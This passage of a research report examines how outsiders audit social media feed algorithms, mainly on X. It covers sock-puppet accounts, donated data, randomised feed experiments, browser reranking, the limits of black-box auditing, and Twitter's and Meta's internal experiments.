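| Kind of post | Share of "Following" feed | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
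|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By authors with large followings | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

Toxic posts had the highest ratio overall, but they started at 3.9%, so a 39.2% rise adds only about 1.5 posts per hundred. The 14.2% rise in political posts adds more than five.

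The most informative result is that X amplified right-leaning posts about equally for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. If it had only been giving people more of what they agree with, it would have amplified these posts only for right-leaning accounts. Right-leaning accounts, by contrast, saw fewer left-leaning posts than in their chronological feed. The test cannot show whether a rule, a trained model or other users' enthusiasm after Trump's victory was responsible.

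The 80% figure for toxic posts needs more caution. The agents opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw, more often than most people on X do. If X counted opening replies as interest, a progressive persona that did so out of curiosity about a hostile post would have signalled that it wanted more such posts. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because they are based on differences between only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas.

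The agents chose accounts to follow from X's suggestions before the test began, and then followed only 13 more between them. Any political tilt in those suggestions was already in the comparison feed, so the ratio would not reveal it.

For the changed profiles, Morosini and colleagues used the difference between the two feeds instead of the ratio, because on many days an account saw no toxic posts in its "Following" feed, which would have meant dividing by zero. Averaged over all personas, changing age, gender or location had little effect. Of 18 estimates, two were statistically significant at the 5% level. An older profile raised the excess of toxic posts in "For You" over "Following" by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the excess of polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither effect remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

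The averages may hide effects that cancel out. Of the 252 estimates for individual personas, 26 passed the significance threshold, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the attributes had no effect, for all six kinds of content. The same profile change seems to have increased the amount of a given kind of content for some personas and reduced it for others. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory, which is fair because the average group had only about 15 working accounts.

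The gender result is especially hard to interpret because X never asked for the accounts' gender, and the team could not check whether it inferred one from a display name. A null result could mean that X does not use gender or that it did not detect the change. One persona's new location was in the same state as the old one, but the service supplying the internet addresses selected them only by state.

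X has since rebuilt its ranking system around the Phoenix model, so all these figures describe an earlier version of the feed. Researchers would have to run the agents again to learn whether the skew remains.

### Data donated by users

Real people's feeds avoid the problem of artificial behaviour. Since 2018, EU data protection law has let users download the personal data that most online services hold on them, which users can then pass to researchers. Clément Henin, who wrote a doctoral thesis on explaining algorithms, told AlgorithmWatch that he preferred this to browser plug-ins because only auditing enthusiasts agree to install those.

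Gauthier's study shows how many participants can be lost, even with payment. Participants could install an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two X feeds to a file, which they then uploaded. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 784 (13%) did so. The researchers could then compare both feeds for the same person, including the one that person did not normally use. A file that a user downloads from the company does not allow this comparison, and researchers depend on the company to make it complete.

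Researchers control none of the variables in donated data, so it is weak evidence of what the algorithm adds. A conservative's feed may be full of conservative posts because of years of deliberate choices about whom to follow. Sorting users by their politics does not solve this when the researcher infers those politics from likes and follows, because earlier recommendations helped shape those likes and follows.

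### Volunteers assigned to a feed setting

Researchers can get better evidence of a feed's effects by deciding at random which feed people use. They can do this on X without the company's cooperation because users can choose between the algorithmic and the chronological feed. In July 2023, Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

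About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the study, so the researchers ran two experiments at once, switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one changed some political opinions. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

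Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the switch. People who had moved to the algorithmic feed were indeed more likely to follow such accounts, and the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also have reacted differently because of traits the surveys did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control.

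In the group with the extension, 89% were on the assigned feed when the researchers checked. For the main estimates, the researchers grouped people by the feed they were assigned, even if they had switched back, so the estimates probably understate the effect of using the feed. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%), but the researchers found that this did not explain the results.

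### Reordering a real feed in the browser

When a platform offers a choice of two feeds, researchers can test only those two unless they build others with a browser extension. The extension intercepts the posts a platform sends to the user's screen and forwards them to the researchers' server, which returns them in a new order. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to the method.

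In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used it on X with 1,256 volunteers in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, one experiment moved the flagged posts far down the feed for a week, and a parallel experiment added more of them. The control groups' feeds kept X's order.

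On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer flagged posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The first effect is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American attitudes. They found no significant difference in reposts, likes or time spent on X.

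In a larger study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Some moved constructive posts up or toxic ones down, while others replaced political posts or added reliable news. Across the 9,386 people analysed, the rankings on average narrowed the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Participants spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X but slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, and reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

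These experiments measure how people react to a feed order the researchers chose, so they reveal little about what the platform's own ranking favours. They can, however, test claims about how users would react, such as a company's claim that a less divisive feed would drive people away. Evidence from X so far gives that claim little support, at least for small changes to the feed.

The method works on the website but not in the phone app, so participants who also used a phone got only part of the treatment. Researchers also cannot promote a post that the platform never sent. Piccardi and colleagues partly got around this by taking extra posts from other participants' feeds, but they still could not use posts that X had not retrieved for anyone in the study.

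### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreements arise because the studies make different comparisons. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) reports a test with 120 scripted accounts on X in October and November 2024, which overlaps with the period Morosini's team studied. In that test, left-leaning accounts saw fewer posts from the other side than politically balanced accounts did. Morosini's team found that left-leaning accounts saw more such posts in their algorithmic feeds than in their own chronological ones.

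Both findings can be right. Suppose right-leaning posts make up 10% of a left-leaning account's algorithmic feed, 8% of its chronological feed and 20% of a balanced account's algorithmic feed. The left-leaning account's algorithmic feed then has 1.25 times the share of right-leaning posts in its chronological feed, but half the share in the balanced account's algorithmic feed. Account behaviour may also have contributed to the difference, since Ye's accounts showed their politics mostly through whom they followed and did not react to posts.

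Despite their different designs, the two studies of X's chronological feed produced similar estimates of how much X amplifies conservative posts. Gauthier's regression estimate is about 20% for 2023, and Morosini's figure is 23% for November 2024. Their figures for left-leaning posts differ much more, at 32% of the chronological feed in Gauthier's study and 6.5% in Morosini's. Morosini's classifier counted only posts that explicitly endorsed a liberal position, and the accounts were new and synthetic, so the two figures should not be used as evidence that liberals stopped posting on X.

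Audits of different platforms can also find different biases. Yasir Zaki, a co-author of the TikTok election study, recalls in *TikTok's algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 U.S. presidential race, study finds* that the same group's earlier audit of YouTube found a left-leaning bias in the United States. The methods were similar, so the platform and the date most likely explain the different results, but the two studies can't separate their effects.

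An account's age may also affect what its feed shows. On the first day Morosini's accounts were active on X, the algorithmic feed contained 22% fewer left-leaning posts than the chronological one, but over the first week the shortfall was 6%. A one-day test can therefore measure how a platform treats new accounts.

The two studies found different effects on hostility between parties because they tested different changes to the feed. Gauthier's volunteers switched between two feeds that could both contain hostile posts, while Piccardi's extension hid those posts. A null result for switching feeds is therefore weak evidence about the effect of hiding hostile posts.

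In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that its bots had fallen into "rabbit holes" of similar TikTok videos, one of them in less than half an hour. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and did not find the effect, according to AlgorithmWatch. TikTok may have changed its system in between, or the bots may have differed in some way that mattered, but the disagreement remains unexplained because nobody could rerun the July feed to check.

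### Cost, terms of service and the law

Synthetic accounts cost less than volunteers, but they are still expensive. Morosini's agents needed a call to GPT-4o for each of about 240,000 posts, plus residential internet addresses, disposable email accounts and software to recover locked profiles. KInIT could not fully automate registration, because platforms may ask for a phone number or set a puzzle that a machine cannot easily solve. Ibrahim and colleagues could use only 323 of their 567 runs, and they stopped on 11 November 2024, two months earlier than planned, when TikTok tightened its bot detection.

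Researchers have to pay volunteers, and many of the people they contact or enrol don't complete the study. YouGov contacted 13,265 people to get the 4,965 participants in Gauthier's study. In the study of five rankings, 17,095 people installed the extension, and a little over half kept it for a week and answered a survey.

Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, so tests with sock puppets usually break these terms. The mildest consequence is that the platform suspends the accounts. Tools on volunteers' own computers carry risks too. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political ads they saw.

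In the United States, researchers long feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In Sandvig v. Barr, the plaintiffs wanted to test job sites for discrimination with fictitious profiles, and in 2020 a federal court in Washington concluded that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under that law. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it does not prevent a platform from closing accounts or suing for breach of contract. Morosini and colleagues, who consulted a law clinic, cite the case as allowing researchers to violate terms of service, which is broader than what the court decided. In 2021 the Supreme Court also read the law narrowly, in a case about a police officer, but left open whether contractual limits on access can ever matter under it.

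European researchers are somewhat better protected when they scrape public data, since the Commission's decision against X rejected contract terms that ban eligible researchers from doing so. The decision less clearly protects someone who opens a false account to see a personalised feed, because the selection of posts is visible only to that account, even though the posts themselves may be public. Researchers who collect volunteers' feeds must also follow data protection law in handling the data of people who wrote the posts, who have not agreed to take part.

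Test accounts can affect those people as well. Morosini's agents published nothing, partly to limit their influence on other users, but they gave about 14,000 likes. X could not tell those likes from real ones unless it detected the accounts. As their test required, KInIT's accounts liked and bookmarked videos that opposed vaccines or claimed the earth is flat.

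## Why outside evidence cannot separate implemented from operating behaviour

A test with sock puppets or volunteers records what certain accounts saw. Researchers can make the record longer and more accurate, but many different systems could still have produced it. Statisticians call this an identification problem. When two explanations predict the same observations, collecting more of those observations does not help researchers choose between them.

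### Six inputs and one visible result

What a user sees at a given moment depends on six things:

feed = F(*c*, *s*, *θ*, *g*, *h*, *K*)

Here *c* is the code, *s* the settings, *θ* the learned parameters of the models, *g* the user's experiment group, *h* the user's profile and history, and *K* the content available at that moment. F stands for running the system on all of them. Implemented behaviour consists of the version of the code, settings and parameters that *g* selects. Operating behaviour is the series of feeds the system produces as users' reactions change *h* and, through retraining, *θ*. An outsider sees the feed and, for a test account, knows most of *h*, but has to guess the rest.

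Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, make a similar argument with three inputs. They write a recommendation as A(D, τ), where A is the algorithm, D its training data and τ the information about the user. A measure computed only from the recommendations cannot assess A, because D or τ may be responsible for the result. Their example is an Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when the app suggests others. A standard diversity measure would score this feed poorly, although it is what the user wants.

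One proposal is to change one input at a time. "Reachability" is the highest probability with which a user could get a particular item recommended by changing a limited number of entries in their own history. For instance, a job seeker who wants to move to another industry should be able to reach postings there. "Stability" is how much one user's recommendations change when the data of a limited number of other users changes. Outsiders can approximate reachability by giving test accounts different histories, though they will miss any history they did not think to try. They cannot measure stability, because that would require retraining the platform's model on different data.

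### Two systems with identical scores

Even an outsider who knew the form of the scoring formula could not recover the weights from the feed. Suppose System 1 gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5. System 2 gives a reply a weight of 13.5, but its model's reply predictions are 5/13.5, or about 37%, as high as System 1's. Predicted replies then add the same amount to a post's score in both systems.

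| | P(like) | P(reply), System 1 | Score, reply weight 5 | P(reply), System 2 | Score, reply weight 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.0037 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 | 0.0111 | 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 |

The two systems give every possible post the same score, because the formula uses only the product of weight and prediction, and *w* × *p* = (*aw*) × (*p*/*a*) for any positive number *a*. Their users would see the same posts in the same order. The two reply weights are the ones X published for 2026 and 2023.

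Someone with access to the platform's logs could tell the systems apart. Suppose the logs cover 10,000 occasions on which users saw posts like B, and that users replied 300 times. System 1 would have predicted 300 replies and System 2 only 111. Chance alone would move the real count by about 17 either way, so there would be little doubt about which system was running. Ranking tends to favour posts whose chances of a reply the model has overestimated, so even a good model's predictions can be slightly high for the posts it displays. That bias could not explain System 2's predictions, which are far too low.

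In System 2, the reply weight of 13.5 compensates for a model that underestimates replies. With accurate predictions, the same weight would be a much stronger preference for replies, and post B would score 0.455 and post A 0.235. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the real reply rate from public counts of views and replies, but they do not have the model's predictions to compare it with.

### Four routes to a more political feed

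The same problem affects findings about content. Suppose 43% of the posts in an algorithmic feed are political, compared with 38% in the chronological feed, about the gap Morosini and colleagues measured on X. Any one of the four explanations below could produce this gap by itself. The arithmetic assumes that, where ranking matters, a post's chance of appearing is proportional to its score.

| Explanation | How it produces 43% | Can an outside experiment rule it out? |
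|---|---|---|
| Explicit boost | A rule multiplies the scores of political posts by 1.23 | No |
| Learned predictions | No rule mentions politics, but the model gives political posts scores that are 23% higher on average | No |
| Different candidate pool | Ranking is neutral, but half the feed comes from unfamiliar accounts, whose posts are 48% political | Yes, as the whole explanation |
| Users' own behaviour | The system matches each feed to what the user clicked on before, and 43% of those clicks were on politics | Yes, with accounts that treat all topics alike |

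To rule out users' behaviour as the cause of the gap, researchers need accounts whose reactions do not depend on whether a post is political, such as accounts that like every tenth post. If the gap persists, their reactions did not cause it. A fixed rule is not enough if it favours some topics. Morosini's agents chose what to like according to their personas, and the team acknowledges that the language model's habits may have affected how much amplification the study measured.

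The candidate pool is harder to exclude as an explanation because the algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. Researchers can compare only the posts by followed accounts in both feeds. If 43% of those posts are political in the algorithmic feed too, the unfamiliar accounts cannot be the whole explanation. The candidate pool may still contribute, because the system may drop some followed accounts' posts before ranking, and outsiders never see the candidate posts that were not shown.

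The first two explanations are the same calculation with the factor of 1.23 in a different place, as with the two reply weights. Auditors can find circumstantial evidence for one over the other. If an account ignores political posts for weeks, a model that personalises well should lower its predictions for that account, while a fixed multiplier would stay the same. But a model that relies mostly on other users' behaviour could also be slow to respond.

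Several explanations may also be true at once, in which case the 43% is their combined effect.

### Unknown experiment groups

Outsiders do not know which accounts get which version of a feed. If researchers assign treatments at random to many accounts, the different versions should not bias the comparison, but the result is an average across versions and may describe none of them. Suppose half the users have a multiplier of 1.5 on political posts and the other half have none. Political posts then make up about 48% of the feed in the first group and 38% in the second. The average is 43%, which does not match the feed in either group.

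Small tests can miss a version. If a feature is on for 2% of users, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 randomly assigned accounts will have it. A platform may also run some experiments only on new accounts, and sock puppets are usually new. Auditors could then learn little from their feeds about the version that established users get.

### Changes between a code release and a test

Published code could help explain a measured skew if it described the system at the time of the test, but X's published code usually has not. Morosini's agents ran in November 2024, between the code updates of July 2023 and September 2025. At the pace Musk had announced, a change every day or two, X would have made several hundred changes between the first of those updates and the test. Bekavac and Mayer also list a post from 19 December 2024, three weeks after the agents stopped, in which Musk announced a major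 overhaul that gave one of the models ten times as many parameters and used three times as much computing power for training.

An auditor who finds a rule in the 2025 code cannot use it to explain the 2024 result, even if the rule matches the result perfectly, because the rule may have been introduced between the two dates, or the overhaul may have changed how much it mattered.

### Feedback between users and the system

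Recommendations affect what people click on, and those clicks affect later recommendations. This makes it hard to tell how much of a feed is due to the user and how much to the system, even when neither changes.

Suppose the political share of next week's feed equals the political share of this week's clicks, and a user is 1.2 times as likely to click on a political post as on any other. The user's taste and the system's rule stay constant.

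| | Start | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 3 weeks | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political share of the feed | 38% | 42% | 47% | 51% | 56% |

A one-week test would show a gap of four percentage points and a four-week test a gap of 18, and both would be correct. An auditor who read the code after four weeks would find the same rule as at the start, and no number close to 56%. The user might truthfully report only a mild preference for politics. The 56% results from the user's taste and the rule together, so there is no correct way to divide it between them. An auditor can only ask what would have happened under a different rule, such as one that kept the share at 38% whatever the user clicked on.

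As with donated data, comparing users whose clicks suggest the same interests does not solve the problem. Morosini and colleagues instead fixed each persona's politics before it used X. Another form of feedback remained, because each account used both feeds and a like in one could change what X showed in the other. They expect this made the feeds more similar, which would make their estimates, if anything, too low.

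Test accounts give researchers some control over the feedback loop between one account and its own feed. Researchers cannot hold constant the slower loop, in which the system is retrained on all users' reactions, and a few hundred test accounts among hundreds of millions will barely affect it. The measures that Akpinar and colleagues propose do not address this slower loop either, because they cover a single recommendation after training. Their paper leaves effects over time for future work.

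### Released code and the live system

A company that publishes code may be running something else, whether through deception, delay or a partial release. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders cannot confirm that disclosed code is the code that runs. Their check for unused components has the same limit, because it follows the connections within the release, and the live system may be connected differently. Morosini and colleagues likewise note that outsiders cannot verify X's code without the model's parameters, the production data and the surrounding infrastructure.

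Outsiders can sometimes show that the code and the live system do not match. For example, X's 2025 release has a 48-hour limit on the age of ordinary ranked posts, so if those posts had regularly been three days old in late 2025, the release could not have described the feed accurately. But finding only recent posts would not have confirmed the release, because many other programs would also show recent posts. Fewer such checks are possible when more of a system's behaviour depends on withheld models and settings, since almost any feed is compatible with code whose weights are unknown.

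### If auditors and users get different answers

The argument so far relies on the assumption that platforms treat test accounts like any other account. Several theoretical studies examine what an audit can guarantee without that assumption. They mostly cover systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and auditors who check whether two groups get favourable answers at similar rates.

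*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) examines audits that rely on an interface run by the audited company. It proves that if this interface is the auditor's only source, answers altered to pass the test can be impossible to detect, however many questions the auditor asks. Such an audit establishes "the compliance of the interface, not the platform". The remedy is a second source that the company does not control, such as records of what ordinary users see. The two sources don't have to match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows, without relying on the company, how often they differ when nothing has been manipulated.

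An auditor can also compare the answers with reference data on what they should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that public reference data offers no protection, because a company that knows what the auditor expects can always give answers that look both fair and honest. Private reference data does limit how much unfairness a company can hide.

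Honest answers during the audit may not be enough either. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider a company that can change its model after the audit, as long as the new model would still give the same answers to the auditor's questions. If the model is flexible enough to fit any data, the auditor can learn nothing from those answers about the remaining cases. In that case, no strategy for choosing questions gives a better guarantee than a random sample. They hope to persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

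These theorems cover yes-or-no decisions, so they do not apply directly to feeds, but auditors of feeds are probably in a weaker position than auditors of such decisions. They cannot repeat a question to catch an inconsistency, because an honest platform can return different posts for two identical requests an hour apart. However, a sock puppet is close to the independent source that the first study calls for, as long as the platform does not recognise it. This is hard to guarantee when platforms look for bots.

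The same study cites discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. Such discrepancies are a good reason to consult a second source, but they are weak evidence of deceit because delays and missing fields can also produce them. A company may also improve its results without treating auditors differently. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) warn that once a regulator announces a measure of harmful exposure, platforms can improve their score on it without reducing harm.

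### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need two further kinds of access. White-box access covers a model's parameters and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers the code, documentation, training data, deployment details and results of the company's own tests.

One objection to black-box testing is that it can miss failures. A system has too many possible inputs to try them all, so testing can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. A model can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. Another objection is that black-box testing gives limited help in fixing the failures it finds. Auditors who see only the final output cannot study the components separately, so they cannot trace a fault to its source. They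 can give the developer examples of bad results, but training on those may leave the underlying problem in place.

Most of the evidence in the paper comes from language and image models, and some of it, such as the advantage of white-box methods for constructing inputs that make a model fail, is less relevant to feeds. The objection about components applies very well to feeds, because retrieval, ranking and moderation all contribute to one list of posts. Casper and colleagues also point out that companies have an interest in this debate. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

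The opposing argument is that a regulator can define and detect harm without knowing its cause. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, consider rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for inputs *x* and *x*′". One of their examples is that articles with medical advice on COVID-19 should be similar for left-leaning and right-leaning users. Their procedure takes *m* posts from each of the two feeds and estimates the *r* parameters, *θ*, that describe each feed's mix of posts. The platform fails if

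(*θ* − *θ*′)ᵀ *I*(*θ*) (*θ* − *θ*′) ≥ (2/*m*) · χ²ᵣ(1 − *ε*)

The left side is the difference between the two estimates, scaled by *I*, the Fisher information, which measures how much information one post gives about *θ*. On the right, χ²ᵣ(1 − *ε*) is a standard statistical threshold, and *ε* is the false-alarm rate the auditor will accept. If the only parameter is the share of political posts and *ε* is 5%, two feeds of 100 posts each fail the test when one share is 38% and the other is about 13 points higher. A five-point gap, from 38% to 43%, fails only with about 725 posts from each feed. These figures assume that posts are independent draws, which is only roughly true of real feeds.

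Cen and Shah prove that if a platform passes the audit, then with enough posts, nobody could reliably tell from a user's later decisions which of the two feeds the user had seen. The procedure needs no access to the code and remains usable when the algorithm changes. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) describes another black-box procedure with the same advantage.

Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, apply the idea to whole feeds. They would require each filtered feed to be similar in content to the same user's "baseline" feed, for example the chronological one. They argue that rules should not depend on a particular algorithm, because a rule written for one algorithm may not suit other platforms or later systems, and because American law protects algorithms as trade secrets. They concede that the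 requirement would not keep conspiracy theories out of the filtered feed of a user who enjoys them, because that user's baseline feed would contain them too.

This argument is convincing for questions of compliance. If a law limits how much two feeds may differ, a platform that exceeds the limit has broken the law whether a rule, a model or the candidate pool caused the difference. But Cen and Shah assume that the auditor can run the algorithm on any input, including invented users, and get a genuine result. No major platform lets outsiders do this. Sock puppets are a slow and imperfect substitute, and an official testing interface would bring back the problem of selective answers.

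Cen and Alur (2024) take a middle position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They consider black-box access the minimum for any meaningful audit because it tests the model in use, and the same code and training data can produce models that behave very differently. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect its parts. Morosini and colleagues add that many of the patterns auditors look for emerge from optimisation and cannot be read in the code.

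According to Cen and Alur, black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so auditors often need more than black-box access, though often not full access to the development process. They suggest that an earlier audit of how Facebook trained its feed might have made the company justify or drop the extra weight it gave emoji reactions. Their claim that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect real behaviour is too strong, since it holds only if the auditor and the users get the same system.

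How much access an audit needs depends on the question it is meant to answer. Outputs alone rarely explain a failure (Casper et al.), but a regulator can often act without an explanation (Cen et al.).

### Questions that need the levels separated

| Audit question | Separate the levels? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do accounts registered to 13-year-olds receive videos about self-harm? | No | The feed itself is the evidence |
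| Does a feedback button reduce the topic a user rejected? | No | Accounts with and without the button press can be compared |
| Are two groups' feeds as similar as a rule requires? | No | The rule concerns only the result |
| Is the company's description of its ranking accurate? | Yes | Different weights can produce the same feed |
| Do paying users gain reach because they pay? | Yes | They may also post more often, or differently |
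| Did the platform's design cause a harm, or did users' choices? | Yes | Either can produce the same feed |
| Will the finding still hold next month? | Yes | A fixed rule, a temporary experiment and a busy news week have different futures |
| What should the platform change? | Yes | The remedy has to act on the component responsible |

The answer "no" has limits. A test of 13-year-olds' accounts can prove that some received harmful videos, but it can't prove that others did not. Cen and Alur note that much of American law considers intent when assigning blame, but the table omits their question about intentions because separating implemented from operating behaviour would not answer it.

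The question about design and users' choices matters most for liability. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from being treated as publishers of users' posts. The DSA also exempts them from liability for users' content under certain conditions. Bekavac and Mayer argue that both protections cover users' content but not the platform's own design decisions. Evidence that a harm came from a boost for paying accounts, for example, could therefore carry legal weight that a sample of harmful posts would not. American law is unsettled on this point. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers algorithmic recommendations.

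Remedies can fail for the same reason. Suppose a regulator orders the platform whose feed is 43% political to stop boosting politics. If a multiplier of 1.23 causes the excess, removing it brings the share back to 38%. If the excess comes from unfamiliar accounts, the platform can truthfully reply that it has no such boost, and the share will stay at 43%.

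## Inside access that could separate the levels: experiments, logs and proofs of execution

The platform in that example could find out why its feed is 43% political by removing the multiplier for a random half of its users, or by rescoring yesterday's posts without it. Outsiders can do neither, but Twitter and Meta have published the results of large experiments on their own users, and researchers have proposed several other ways to let outsiders examine the inside of a feed.

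| Form of access | What it could settle | What it would leave open | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments run by the platform | Whether one version of the system changes feeds or opinions more than another | Which component is responsible, unless the versions differ in only one | Twitter's study of 2020 feeds; Meta's 2020 election project |
| Results of internal A/B tests | The effects of changes the company tried | The effects of changes it never tried | Mostly leaks and company papers |
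| Logs with replay | Why the system ranked one post above another on a given occasion | How users would have reacted to a different feed | Vetted researchers can request logs, but regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026 |
| Dated releases of code and settings | Which rules and weights the company says applied on a given day | Whether the live system used them | X, in part |
| Proofs of execution | Whether a particular model produced a particular score | Whether the inputs were honest and the effects acceptable | Research demonstrations on small models |

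### Twitter's chronological control group

When Twitter introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared what this group saw in 2020 with what a sample of 4% of the other accounts saw. Most of the research team worked at Twitter. The control group had nearly two million daily active accounts, far more than any outside test could recruit, and its members had not chosen the chronological timeline.

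The main comparison covers posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. For each party, Huszár and colleagues counted the users who encountered at least one of its posts. A user encountered a post if half of it stayed on screen for half a second. An amplification of 0% means the party reached the same proportion of users in both groups, and 100% means ranking doubled its reach.

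In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was not significant. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones. These figures are based on the number of people reached, so ranking can amplify every party at once. They are not comparable with the 23% that Morosini's team measured for right-leaning posts, which was a change in those posts' share of the feed.

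When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, the pattern disappeared, and amplification had no significant association with party. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. In an invented example, two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's reach from 10 to 20 users in a hundred.

| | Combined reach, chronological | Combined reach, ranked | Party's amplification |
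|---|---|---|---|
| Party L | 20 (the two audiences are separate) | 30 (10 users see both politicians) | 50% |
| Party R | 10 (the two audiences are identical) | 30 (10 users see both politicians) | 200% |

Someone who wanted to know whether the algorithm favoured the right would get a different answer from each measure, even with complete exposure records.

The study provides strong evidence about operating behaviour but little about implementation. As in later tests of X, a figure like the 167% combines the effects of ranking and of a wider choice of posts. Huszár and colleagues suggest that the parties' different strategies on Twitter may explain the gap, and leave the mechanism to further research. They also note that the two groups influenced each other, since people in the control group saw posts that others had found through ranking and then shared. This probably made the measured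 effects too small. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study changed partly because of the experiment.

X has since changed owners and rebuilt its ranking, and the study now describes a system that no longer exists.

### Meta's 2020 election experiments

Meta let outside academics work with its staff on experiments during the 2020 US election. In the best-known experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left the others on the ranked feed. Columbia Journalism Review reports a sample of more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram. The journal *Science* published the results in July 2023. *Context matters in social media*, by the journal's editors Thorp and Vinson (2024), reports that people with the chronological feed spent less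 time on the site, but their political attitudes did not change substantially. The ranked Facebook feed contained 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) presented this partnership as the first of its kind at any technology company. Meta said that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence and that it had not paid them. Michael Wagner, a professor who independently observed the project, reported that Meta supplied virtually all the data the academics requested, but he described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

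During the experiment, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranked feed to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) noticed that these changes altered the control condition and that the 2023 paper had not reported them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after 3 November 2020 and stayed lower until March. They concluded that the changes might account for a considerable part of the 40.9%, and that the 2023 paper could mislead readers about how the feed normally behaves.

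A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures might have affected the result. Suppose they cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% from 3 November, which is 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and left the chronological feed alone. Without them, the ranked feed would have contained about 32% less such content than the chronological one, instead of 40.9% less. To explain the whole difference, the measures would have had to cut the share by about 73%. On these assumptions, allowing for the measures makes the difference smaller but doesn't reverse it. The 24% is uncertain because it comes from a comparison over time and uses a different definition of "untrustworthy".

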